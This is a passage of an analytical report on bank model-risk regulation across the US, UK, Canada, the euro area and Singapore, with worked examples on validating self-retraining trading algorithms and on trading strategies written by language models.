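Outcomes analysis is much weaker for a model that changes often. If the bank refits its value-at-risk model every month, each version lasts about 21 trading days. A version that underestimates risk, so that losses exceed its estimate on 3% of days instead of 1%, still has a 53% chance (0.97²¹) of going the whole month without such a loss. The bank can pool the results of 12 versions to get enough data, but this tests the refitting procedure rather than any particular version.

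### Effective challenge

US guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's weaknesses, the independence to judge it objectively, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Validation achieves little if developers can ignore it. A junior validator who finds a flaw in a model that earns $50 million a year may have the expertise and independence but lack the standing to stop its use.

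*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the old and new guidance. The 2011 text based effective challenge on "incentives, competence, and influence", and discussed separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. Under the 2026 text, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises it.

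The change is partly justified, because a separate validation department can still approve every model it receives. But an examiner can verify a reporting line much more easily than the rigour of a review. If validators' bonuses depend on the profits of the desk that uses the model, they have a reason to approve it, however expert they are.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 asked banks to list and document their models, have independent staff validate them, review each one at least once a year, and report to senior management and the board.

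It also described specific tests, including parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank runs the original and adjusted versions of a model side by side and compares the outputs of both with actual outcomes.

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the three parts of validation but is much shorter and leaves most of the detail to the bank. Orrick notes that it no longer discusses parallel outcomes analysis, early warning measures or checks of a model's computer code. Banks can still use all three. Leaving out parallel outcomes analysis is unfortunate for self-modifying models, because this analysis directly tests whether retraining has improved a forecast.

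SR 26-2 also drops the fixed annual review, which makes more sense for self-modifying models. The timing of validation now depends partly on how often and how extensively a model changes. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, describes validation teams that applied annual cycles to models that updated in real time. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

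SR 26-2 has no separate advice on models that update themselves. It describes recalibration as something a bank considers after a model's performance has deteriorated. A model that recalibrates every night does so as part of normal operation, and the bank has to work out for itself when the accumulated changes call for a new validation.

The agencies also accept that checking a model's theory may be impractical, and suggest interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models instead. A bank could support an opaque forecast by showing that it consistently beats a simple formula, without explaining how it works. Benchmarking may miss errors, however, if both models were trained on the same faulty data.

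### Which models and banks SR 26-2 covers

Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex method or system that relies on statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity and also included mathematical theories. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as ordinary spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software that does not rely on such theories.

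JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still qualify, because the exclusion depends on the calculation, not the software that performs it. The two-feature regression from the start of the report is harder to classify. It clearly applies statistical theory, but the agencies do not define "complex", and a bank could argue that a formula with two weights is too simple to count.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. The previous threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or have activities outside traditional community banking.

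The effort a bank spends on a model should depend on the model's risk. SR 26-2 distinguishes inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data, from materiality, which consists of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier because of their purpose.

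Suppose two banks use the same model to predict mortgage defaults, one for $50 million of loans and the other for $50 billion. The model's inherent risk is the same, but the second bank's exposure is a thousand times larger, so it should validate the model much more thoroughly. The first bank may classify the model as immaterial and do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. If the first bank also uses the model to meet a regulatory requirement, that use makes the model more material despite the small portfolio.

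"Material" here describes a model, whereas in RTS 6 it describes a change to an algorithm, so a bank can make a change that is material in the RTS 6 sense to a model that is not material in the sense used here.

### What happens to a bank that departs from the guidance

The agencies state in SR 26-2 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. That qualifier is consistent with a footnote in SR 26-2, which preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from insufficient management of model risk.

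In practice, an examiner probably cannot criticise a bank merely for skipping a validation. The examiner would have to show that the bank broke a law or acted unsafely, which is much easier after a large loss than before one. But a bank that relied on an unvalidated model to calculate its capital might be acting unsafely even if nothing had gone wrong.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and the agencies deliberately abandoned that approach.

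### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Other AI models remain covered, including machine-learning models that forecast prices. A bank must use its general risk management to determine the controls for the excluded systems.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI and covers banks' market activities. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term a presidential order introduced that autumn.

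The OCC bases the framework mainly on the possible consequences of a failure and on how much a system can do without human approval, and less on how advanced the technology is. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the framework, a bank may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to a system's rate of change and its reliance on continuously updated models. This is more specific than anything in SR 26-2, but like SR 26-2, the framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess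 themselves. Banks still have good reason to read it, because it indicates what examiners may ask.

State authorities supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella organisation published its own AI guide for examiners, with suggested questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### How banks, lawyers and critics received the US change

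Banks welcomed SR 26-2. RiskTemplate quotes Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, as saying that the old guidance "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate.

Law firms mostly described the change as a move from detailed instructions to broad principles. Orrick suggested that banks review their lists of models, since the narrower definition may remove some tools. It also suggested that they reconsider internal policies that require validation on a fixed cycle. Davis Polk was more cautious about how far the agencies had pulled back and stressed that they could still act against unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell likewise took the disclaimer to mean only that departing from the guidance may not "by itself" lead to criticism.

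Much of the criticism concerned the exclusion of newer AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in the same publication, adds that banks remain responsible for the risks of the excluded AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried and argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

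There is a broader political dispute over how readily supervisors should criticise banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make criticism harder, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The disclaimer in SR 26-2 reflects the same approach as these policies, though the demand was not specifically about SR 26-2.

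Annual validation works poorly for a self-modifying model that changes 250 times a year, so the old guidance needed revision. But SR 26-2 removes the fixed interval without suggesting another trigger for validation, such as a limit on accumulated change, and it gives examiners little power to require one.

### The UK's five principles

The PRA published *SS1/23*, its model-risk principles for banks, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They cover UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms if they have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. At these firms, the principles apply to all models that inform business decisions, including bought ones, not just to capital models.

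1. **Model identification and risk classification.** The bank lists its models and ranks them by risk.
2. **Governance.** The bank makes one or more senior managers responsible for its whole approach to model risk.
3. **Development, implementation and use.** The bank sets standards for data, testing, documentation and changes to models.
4. **Independent validation.** People who did not develop the model check it.
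5. **Risk mitigants.** The bank adjusts or restricts models that have known weaknesses or perform badly.

The PRA expects banks to manage the risks of machine learning as part of managing models in general, "regardless of technology", and none of its five principles is specifically about AI. Under the PRA's definition, a model's output can be qualitative, so a language model that writes a summary can qualify, whereas the US definition requires quantitative estimates.

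The PRA does not require every model to be explainable, but a bank may consider interpretability and explainability when it assesses a model's complexity. A model that is hard to explain may therefore end up in a higher risk class and face stricter validation. Treliant's *Machine learning and AI* describes the underlying concern that a modern model may have millions of weights with no intelligible business meaning.

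The PRA is clearer than the US agencies about models that recalibrate themselves. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), the PRA expects banks to assess the sum of the changes over a long enough period to tell whether they need to intervene. The PRA says in *PS6/23*, the policy statement that introduced the final text, that it combined this expectation with the one on model changes.

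Suppose a model estimates that 2% of a bank's borrowers will default, and each monthly recalibration lowers the estimate by 0.02 percentage points. No single change looks important, and a quarterly review would show a fall of only 0.06 points. But after two years the estimate is 1.52%, so on £1 billion of equal loans the bank expects £15.2 million to default instead of £20 million. The PRA does not specify how long the review period must be, so the bank has to justify its choice. The PRA was worried about accumulated changes almost three years before ESMA raised the same problem for trading algorithms.

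### Canada's guideline for 2027

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has finished its new model-risk guideline, *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. It has no exception for generative AI.

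OSFI's guidance covers explainability at almost every stage of a model's life. Developers set explainability requirements based on the model's purpose, its autonomy, the applicable regulations and the possible effect on customers. Reviewers then confirm that the model's outputs are "appropriately explainable", and before deployment the institution checks that the right people receive the explanations. For "black box" or autonomous models, the institution should also consider whether it needs other controls. OSFI expanded this guidance after institutions asked for more detail during the consultation.

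OSFI anticipates models with "dynamic self-learning" and asks for monitoring that can handle the greater potential for drift and "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model changes its own parameters. It also lists parameter changes among the events that should prompt a review. Read literally, this would require a review after every nightly retraining, and ESMA's definition of a material change raises the same difficulty. OSFI's approach is more flexible, because the extent of a review depends on the model's risk rating and institutions set their own criteria for material modifications. A short automatic comparison might be enough for a low-risk model, but probably not for one that matters greatly to the institution.

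For every model with more than negligible risk, institutions must record its version, deployment date, reviewer, approver and data sources, and the other models it depends on. They should also keep retired models for a time as a benchmark or fallback. These records are close to those the AFM proposed for trading firms and go well beyond what RTS 6 expressly requires.

### The ECB's guide to capital models

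The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide covers models that banks use, with permission, to calculate the capital they must hold against credit risk, market risk and the risk that a trading partner fails to pay. It does not cover trading algorithms. A market-risk model estimates how much a bank could lose on its positions, whether a person or a program acquired them.

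In its guide, the ECB says it wants machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide is not binding, but it explains how the ECB interprets EU capital law, which is binding. Under that law, a bank needs permission before it materially changes an approved model. A bank whose capital model retrained itself freely could therefore break the law, so it would have to keep automatic changes small or freeze the model between approvals.

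### Singapore's guidelines on AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions, including brokers and fund managers as well as banks, and to all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents.

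Institutions may phase in the guidelines. They should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. In its 2025 draft, MAS listed explainability, human oversight, monitoring and change management among the life-cycle controls, so the provisions most relevant to a self-modifying model probably belong to the later phase. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether institutions need further guidance on agents, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

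### The five approaches compared

| Text | Binding force | Explanation | Self-updating models | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, United States | Guidance; no criticism for non-compliance alone | Not required; benchmarking may be enough | No separate treatment; frequency of change affects validation | Excluded |
| SS1/23, United Kingdom | Supervisory expectation | May affect a model's risk class | Banks assess the sum of recalibrations | Not excluded |
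| E-23, Canada, from May 2027 | Supervisory guideline | Expected, to a degree that depends on use | Processes for self-changing parameters and drift | Not excluded |
| ECB guide, euro area | Non-binding guide to binding capital law | Expected for machine-learning models | Material changes need permission under capital law | Only within a capital model |
| MAS guidelines, Singapore, from October 2027 | Guidelines | Among the controls in the 2025 draft | Monitoring and change management in the 2025 draft | Included |

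None of these five texts is itself binding, so their force differs mainly in what a supervisor may do when a bank departs from them. The PRA can use SS1/23 to criticise a bank's risk management before anything has gone wrong, but a US examiner who cites only SR 26-2 cannot. None of the texts requires a bank to explain every output of every model. The Canadian text gives the most detail on how much explanation a particular use needs.

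The differences in the table may matter less for the largest banks. A bank that uses one forecasting model in New York, London and Toronto would find it awkward to track accumulated recalibrations in London and ignore them in New York. It will probably apply the stricter standard everywhere, because separate procedures for the same model would cost more than they saved. A bank that operates only in the United States has no such reason to go beyond SR 26-2.

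## Validating a self-modifying trading algorithm under bank model-risk rules

Suppose a large London bank makes markets in 500 shares with an algorithm whose forecasting model retrains every night. The bank must comply with the British version of RTS 6, and its supervisor, the PRA, also expects it to follow the model-risk principles in SS1/23. These principles cover any method that fits their definition of a model, although they do not mention trading algorithms. The bank's validator, who had no part in building the algorithm, must decide what to check, how thoroughly, and how long the result stays valid when about 250 versions trade in a year.

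The most specific guidance on validating these algorithms is an industry document, FMSB's *Statement of Good Practice for the application of a model risk management* (2024). It contains nine recommended practices for electronic trading algorithms and six worked examples, but no separate advice on models that retrain themselves. Firms may depart from it without being presumed to have broken a rule.

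### Deciding what the model is

Either a whole algorithm or one of its components can be a model. FMSB tells firms to ask whether a method produces a quantitative estimate and whether it applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory. For example, it counts a complex statistical estimate of a share's midpoint as a model, but not a simple weighted average of recent prices. A bank cannot avoid the label by arguing that its trading controls make validation unnecessary.

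The London bank's price forecast is clearly a model, but the rules that turn it into orders are harder to classify. In *Emerging themes and challenges in algorithmic trading and machine learning*, Ghose (2020) observed that common definitions of a model treat much of an algorithm's code as "business logic", which leaves it outside model-risk review. Ghose also warned that components that each work as expected can still behave unexpectedly together.

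For example, a rule might buy 1,000 shares for every five percentage points by which the forecast probability of a price rise exceeds 50%. If retraining moves a typical forecast from 55% to 65%, the typical order grows from 1,000 to 3,000 shares. A validator who checks only the forecast might record an improvement in accuracy and miss the larger orders.

| What the bank treats as the model | What the validator checks | What the validator may miss |
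|---|---|---|
| The forecast | Inputs, assumptions and accuracy | How the rules turn forecasts into orders |
| The whole algorithm | Orders, positions and profits in different markets | A weak forecast that good hedging conceals |
| The retraining procedure | Training data, settings, acceptance tests and the range of versions they produce | One bad version |

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) supports including the retraining procedure. It defines dynamic models as those able to "adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously", and the PRA expects banks to test material changes that build up in them over time. The bank could therefore list the forecast and its retraining procedure as one model. It could treat the order rules separately, because the PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant principles to complex rule-based methods that materially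 affect business decisions.

A reinforcement-learning program is harder to divide into parts, because it learns which orders to send. The British definition of a model covers it, since a model's output need not be a number. A bank might argue that the American definition does not, because an order is not a quantitative estimate. That argument is weak if the program chooses orders by estimating the reward from each one.

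### Ranking the model by risk

The validator next has to decide how much scrutiny the model needs. The PRA expects banks to rate each model's complexity and its materiality, which is based on the model's size and importance to the business. The forecast would probably score high on both complexity and materiality.

FMSB would let the bank lower the ranking because of its trading controls. It distinguishes inherent risk, which counts only safeguards inside the model, from residual risk, which remains after all the other controls. In one example, a firm with a large market share has a high-risk pricing model but strong limits on the prices it can quote. FMSB accepts a low ranking, limited checks of the model's accuracy and a validation that concentrates on the price limits. In a similar example, a firm validates its model in depth and builds rival models for comparison, which FMSB suggests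 may be a disproportionate use of resources.

By contrast, Canada's supervisor, OSFI, wants inherent risk to determine how often and how thoroughly an institution reviews a model, and does not expect residual risk to drive the model's governance. The PRA's text seems closer to OSFI's position because it bases the complexity rating on risk before any mitigating action.

FMSB's approach can miss a fall in forecast accuracy. Suppose the algorithm gains 1p a share when its forecast is right and loses 1p when it is wrong, before costs. At 54% accuracy, it earns an average of 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08p a share. At 52%, it earns 0.04p. If it trades 50 million shares a day, the fall costs the bank £20,000 a day, or £5 million a year. This would not trigger price or size limits, because every order would still look normal.

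FMSB reasonably argues that errors in trading models show up quickly. A bank may wait years to learn whether a mortgage model was right, but it can check a one-second price forecast after one second. FMSB also acknowledges that an algorithm can make many trades before anyone acts on an error. Strong controls justify lighter validation of the largest possible loss, but they are a poor reason to skip checks for small persistent losses or manipulation within the limits.

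The ranking can be wrong. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for meetings with regulated firms, reported that some firms' model lists did not match their own policies. A policy might rate every AI model as at least medium in complexity while the list rated some as low. The PRA also warned that using the same technique in many portfolios can create a larger combined risk. If the London bank listed a separate forecasting model for each of its 500 shares, it might rank every one as immaterial even though they all depended on the same training code.

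### Checking whether the model is sound

The validator reviews the forecast's purpose, method, assumptions and data. If the model was trained on data from January to March, the validator should test it on data from April. A common mistake is to set aside a random tenth of the training data for testing instead. The PRA points out that such a split may not reveal a model's failure in new conditions, because both parts come from the same sample.

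The validator also has to be careful with explanations of the model's forecasts. The PRA presented research in which the true importance of each feature was known, and several popular explanation methods got the ranking wrong because of correlations between features. In one result, the 35th most important feature ranked second. The PRA concluded that these methods are likely to mislead, so a plausible list of a forecast's main inputs is weak evidence that the model is sound.

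Comparing the forecast with another model's is more reliable, but Ghose notes that trading firms keep their models secret, so a bank cannot easily use a rival's. The London bank instead keeps a frozen copy of the last validated version, runs it without letting it trade, and compares its forecasts with those of the retrained versions. If the frozen copy does just as well for months, nightly retraining adds risk without improving the forecast.

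### How long a fall in accuracy takes to detect

The validator needs a performance threshold that triggers an investigation. Suppose the forecast was right 54% of the time at validation, and the bank wants to know if this falls to 52%. The validator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a normal distribution, these choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.84. The number of independent forecasts needed is

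n = [(1.645 × √(0.54 × 0.46) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / (0.54 − 0.52)]² ≈ 3,840

The algorithm makes millions of forecasts a day, but they are far from independent. Forecasts made one second apart tend to be right or wrong together, as do forecasts for two bank shares. The validator must estimate how many independent forecasts a day's forecasts are equivalent to, and the result of the validation depends heavily on that estimate.

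| Independent forecasts a day | Trading days needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 193 |
| 200 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 2 |

With 200 a day, the test takes about a month, and the bank should investigate if accuracy over 20 days drops below 52.7%. The calculation assumes that accuracy falls suddenly to 52% at the start of the period and stays there. A gradual decline would take longer to detect.

Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the bank runs it 12 times a year on a healthy model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Reducing the chance to 1% per test lengthens each test to 32 days. With eight of these longer tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 8%.

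The frozen copy makes the comparison faster because both models forecast the same market. Suppose the frozen copy disagrees with the retrained versions on 10% of forecasts and is right in six out of ten of these cases. The retrained versions are two percentage points less accurate overall, and about 1,540 forecasts, or eight days, are enough to detect the difference. But if a faulty data feed reduces both models' accuracy equally, the comparison won't detect the problem, so the bank needs both tests.

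FMSB wants thresholds to focus more on material harm than on accuracy. It criticises a fictional firm that rebuilt a model because its accuracy had dropped during a market upheaval, although nobody had suffered a material loss. The rebuild may well have been excessive, but it was reasonable to investigate the drop, because a bank that waits for material harm before investigating will already have suffered some.

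### Validating the procedure instead of each version

The validator cannot judge each version by its results, because a version that trades for one day produces only 200 independent forecasts. Its measured accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a version with a true accuracy of 52% will often appear better than one with 54%. Reviewing all 250 versions in depth would also be impractical.

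The validator can learn more by testing the retraining procedure than by testing individual versions of the algorithm. The bank repeats the retraining for each of 500 past nights, using only the data available on that night, and tests each resulting version on the following day. This gives 100,000 independent forecasts, enough to estimate the procedure's average accuracy to within about 0.3 percentage points. It also shows how much the versions differ and whether the procedure regularly produces bad versions in some types of market.

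The validator should then try to make the procedure fail. Staff could remove an hour of data, duplicate a day, or record some prices in pounds instead of pence. A sound procedure rejects the damaged data or the model trained on it, and validating one good version would not show whether it does.

Even a thorough validation of the procedure leaves several things unproved. If none of the 500 versions tested is faulty, the true rate of faulty versions could still be as high as 3 / 500 = 0.6%, or 1.5 a year. The uncertainty is greater still because the versions are not independent. If each learns from the previous 63 trading days, successive versions share 62 of those days, and the whole test contains fewer than ten non-overlapping periods.

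The test also does not cover markets unlike any in those 500 days, and like any replay of past prices, it leaves out the effect of the algorithm's own orders. This omission matters most for a program that learns from its own trades, since different trades would have produced different training data. For such a program, the bank would have to test the procedure in a simulator that reacts to orders, or freeze the program and validate each version before release.

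### What may change without a new validation

Under FMSB's approach, whether a change needs validation depends on the model's risk ranking, how much the method changes and the effect on inherent risk. Ordinary retraining changes the weights but not the method, so most nightly versions would not need their own validation under this approach.

The bank's criteria also need to catch the combined effect of many small changes. The bank can combine automatic checks, a monthly sample and triggers for a full revalidation.

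| When | What the bank checks | What happens if a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every night, automatically | Complete training data; decisions in replayed situations; a short set of manipulation tests; accuracy on one day held back from training | The previous version stays live and a person investigates |
| Every month | Three versions chosen at random and the one that changed most | The validator restricts the model or orders a full revalidation |
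| After a trigger | The forecast, the retraining procedure and their use in the algorithm | The bank uses a fallback model until it has fixed the problem |
| Every year | The same full revalidation, even without a trigger | The same |

The nightly accuracy check can catch only large faults. With 200 independent forecasts, the bank might reject a version that scores below 43%, three standard errors under the expected 54%. A threshold of 52% would reject more than a quarter of good versions.

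In the monthly review, the validator retrains each selected version from the stored code and data, checks that the result matches the version that traded, and examines a sample of its orders. Over a year, this covers 36 versions chosen at random. If 12 of the 250 versions share a hidden fault, there is about an 85% chance that those 36 include at least one of them. If only one version is faulty, the chance is 14%.

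The bank could require a full revalidation in any of these cases:

- accuracy over 20 days falls below 52.7%
- the retrained versions are more than 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the frozen copy over eight days
- a new version decides differently from the last validated version in more than 5% of replayed situations
- the nightly checks reject three versions in a row
- someone changes the features, the training method, the data supplier or the markets in which the algorithm trades

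These numbers suit only this example, and the bank would have to justify its own. The PRA recommends clear, quantitative triggers, but found that firms' policies generally did not set quantitative limits for monitoring. It also warned that checking a dynamic model every six months may not be often enough. In the example, 125 versions would trade between two such checks, and a fall in accuracy to 52% could cost £2.5 million. A bank that detected the fall after 20 days would lose £400,000.

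The PRA suggests approving fallback models in advance, because a model may deteriorate too quickly for the bank to repair it. The frozen copy could serve as one if its forecasts are still good enough. Otherwise, the bank could use a simple formula with lower trading limits, or stop the algorithm.

### Trading rules and model-risk rules compared

The validator's work overlaps with what RTS 6 already requires, but RTS 6 mainly protects the market from disorderly or abusive trading, while SS1/23 protects the bank from bad decisions based on models.

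| Requirement or expectation | Trading rules (RTS 6) | Model-risk rules (SS1/23) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Control of material changes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular review | Annual self-assessment | Revalidation at intervals that depend on the model's ranking |
| Order limits, real-time alerts and kill functionality | Yes | Not specifically |
| Surveillance for market abuse | Yes | No |
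| Sound theory and suitable data | Not specifically | Yes |
| Comparison with alternative models | No | Yes, where practicable |
| Independence | Real-time monitors do not report to the trader | Validators do not report to developers or model owners |

An algorithm can pass one set of checks and fail the other. A forecast that is right only 50% of the time may cause no disorder if the algorithm trades small quantities, but it has no value as a model. A program that spoofs successfully may look excellent in a profit analysis, but it breaks the market rules.

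In SS5/18, the PRA expects a bank's management body to understand its algorithmic trading and the most important risk controls. In SS1/23, it also expects the board to understand the limitations of the bank's most material models and challenge their results.

The two approaches conflict most over speed. If a full validation takes four weeks, the bank will have produced about 20 newer versions by the time the validator approves the one under review. FMSB therefore accepts that firms may sometimes validate a change after releasing it. In its example, a country unexpectedly removes its capital controls, and trading volume in its currency rises while volatility falls. A firm changes its pricing model as soon as a person designated by senior management has reviewed the decision. It then monitors the model more closely and leaves the full validation until the next periodic review.

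Postponing validation is reasonable for a rare event, but a trading desk can claim every night that the market has changed and that waiting would be expensive. If the bank routinely accepts this argument, it will no longer validate changes before release. FMSB notes that even if the bank postpones the model-risk validation, Article 11 of RTS 6 still requires a person to review a material change before it goes live.

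A shortage of people who understand both trading and machine learning also causes delays. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), firms reported that cautious risk staff may hold up the use of AI, partly because expertise is scarce. Ghose described a related dilemma, in which the people most able to challenge a trading model often work with those who built it, while independent reviewers may know less about it.

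FMSB suggests dividing a validation among several independent groups and reusing work that other control staff have already done. One group could check the statistics while another tests the trading limits, and the bank could use the same test results for its RTS 6 self-assessment. FMSB also suggests giving validators access to the source code, which is easier than rewriting long documents after every change. The PRA would still expect documentation that lets an outside expert understand the model and replicate its results.

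Proprietary trading firms outside banking groups fall outside the scope of SS1/23, so they generally face only the trading rules. The Amsterdam firm could therefore run the same algorithm as the London bank without independent validation of its forecast. The difference is partly justified because a failure at a trading firm is less likely to endanger depositors, but a bad order has the same effect on other traders whoever sends it.

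### Whether existing frameworks are enough

Industry argues that the existing rules can accommodate learning algorithms. FMSB said in February 2026 that model-risk guidance provides a "robust foundation" for AI and that there was no clear need for a separate framework. It argued that risk depends more on the task an algorithm performs than on the technique it uses. Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables also supported the PRA's approach, and several described SS1/23 as pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

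Part of the case against this view comes from concessions by the same groups. Several firms at the roundtables thought that traditional validation, which emphasizes understanding a model's inner workings, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of outcomes instead. FMSB acknowledges that market-making programs that learn from their own trades would make it harder to decide how to test a system and whether its controls are reasonable.

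FMSB's argument relied on both SS1/23 and SR 11-7. Two months later, the US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the less demanding SR 26-2.

The industry's view is convincing for a price forecast inside fixed rules. The London bank could build its whole scheme on SS1/23 without a new law, although it would have to supply every number itself. The view is much less convincing for a program that chooses its own orders, because neither set of rules covers how to validate what the program might learn next.

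## Trading systems whose code is written by AI

Retraining changes the numbers a trading algorithm uses to make forecasts but leaves its code unchanged. A self-programming system writes code, so it can also change which inputs the algorithm uses, when it buys, how much it buys and when it cancels orders. Firms first did this by randomly combining and altering trading rules. They can now use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write software.

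### Evolved trading rules

Genetic programming represents a trading rule as a tree of conditions. A computer generates random rules, scores each by its profit on past prices, keeps the best and swaps branches between them. It might combine "buy if the price is above its 50-day average" and "buy if volume has risen and the price has fallen" into "buy if the price is above its 50-day average and has fallen". Such a rule can respond to prices that were not in the data used to evolve it, unlike the fixed list of trades evolved in Mizuta's manipulation experiment.

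Early results were mixed. In *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, Allen and Karjalainen (1999) evolved rules for the S&P 500 index using daily prices from 1928 to 1995. After trading costs, the rules did not consistently beat holding the index. Neely, Weller and Dittmar had found profitable rules for currencies two years earlier.

Evolved rules can be tedious to read because scoring them on profit does not favor short rules. One branch might be "the larger of the price and its average exceeds the price", which means that the price is below its average. A reviewer can easily simplify one such branch, but a rule may contain dozens.

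### How a language model writes a strategy

A language model starts from ideas in its training text instead of random rules, and it gives reasons in ordinary English. A typical system works in a loop:

1. **Goal.** A person supplies the data, the permitted functions and a score, and asks for a signal that forecasts share prices one minute ahead.
2. **Idea.** The model proposes that a surplus of buy orders matters more when it is unusually large for that share.
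3. **Code.** The model turns the idea into a short program.
4. **Trial run.** Another program runs the code. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which corrects the code.
5. **Backtest.** The system replays past prices and calculates the profit.
6. **Revision.** The model receives the results, for example that the strategy loses money after 15:00, and proposes a change. The loop then returns to the second step.

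The third step might produce this:

```
surplus = (bid_volume - ask_volume) / (bid_volume + ask_volume)
signal  = (surplus - mean(surplus, day)) / std(surplus, day)
if signal > 2:
    buy(100)
```

The code is short and runs without an error message, but it makes a serious mistake by comparing the current surplus with the average for the whole day, so at 10:00 the backtest uses data from the afternoon. The strategy may look excellent in the backtest, but nobody could trade it. The loop makes this worse because it keeps whatever scores well.

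Li, Yang and colleagues described *R&D-Agent-Quant* in 2025. The system improves both a forecasting model and its inputs, and uses past results to choose which to work on next. The researchers reported up to twice the annual return of established sets of inputs, with 70% fewer inputs. Their main test covered shares in large Chinese companies from 2017 to August 2020.

The test period is the main weakness. The language models that wrote the code were trained on text published after 2020, which probably included research on signals that had worked in those years. The design of the forecasting model may therefore reflect information from the test period, even though the forecasting model itself was not trained on data from that period. A fairer test would use only prices from after the language models' training ended.

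Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested strategies in which language models choose the trades directly. The advantages that earlier papers had reported largely disappeared in tests on more than 100 shares over two decades.

Automated search also produces impressive results by chance. The Sharpe ratio divides a strategy's annual return above the interest rate by the volatility of that return. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but a measurement over T years has a standard error of about 1/√T, so the best of many worthless strategies will look good.

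| Independent strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio to expect, one-year test | Four-year test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Many investors would be pleased with a Sharpe ratio above 1, but a system that tests enough strategies can find one by chance. Successive revisions of one idea resemble each other, so 1,000 runs count as fewer than 1,000 independent attempts. But a language model can try 1,000 ideas in days, while a researcher might need years. The reviewer therefore needs a log of everything the system discarded and a final set of data that the system has never used.

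### What investment firms say they run

The hedge fund firm Man Group told Bloomberg in 2025 that it had built a system called AlphaGPT, which proposes trading signals, writes the code and backtests it. A human investment committee must approve the signals, as it does ideas from the firm's researchers. The firm chose what to disclose, and the committee's approval does not show how closely anyone read the code.

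JPMorgan and the other large firms named at the start of the report do not let AI decide trades on its own. FMSB does not expect firms to hand supervision of trading to AI in the near term.

A firm could truthfully report that it uses no generative AI in live trading even if a language model wrote most of its algorithm, because the finished program may contain only ordinary arithmetic and fixed conditions.

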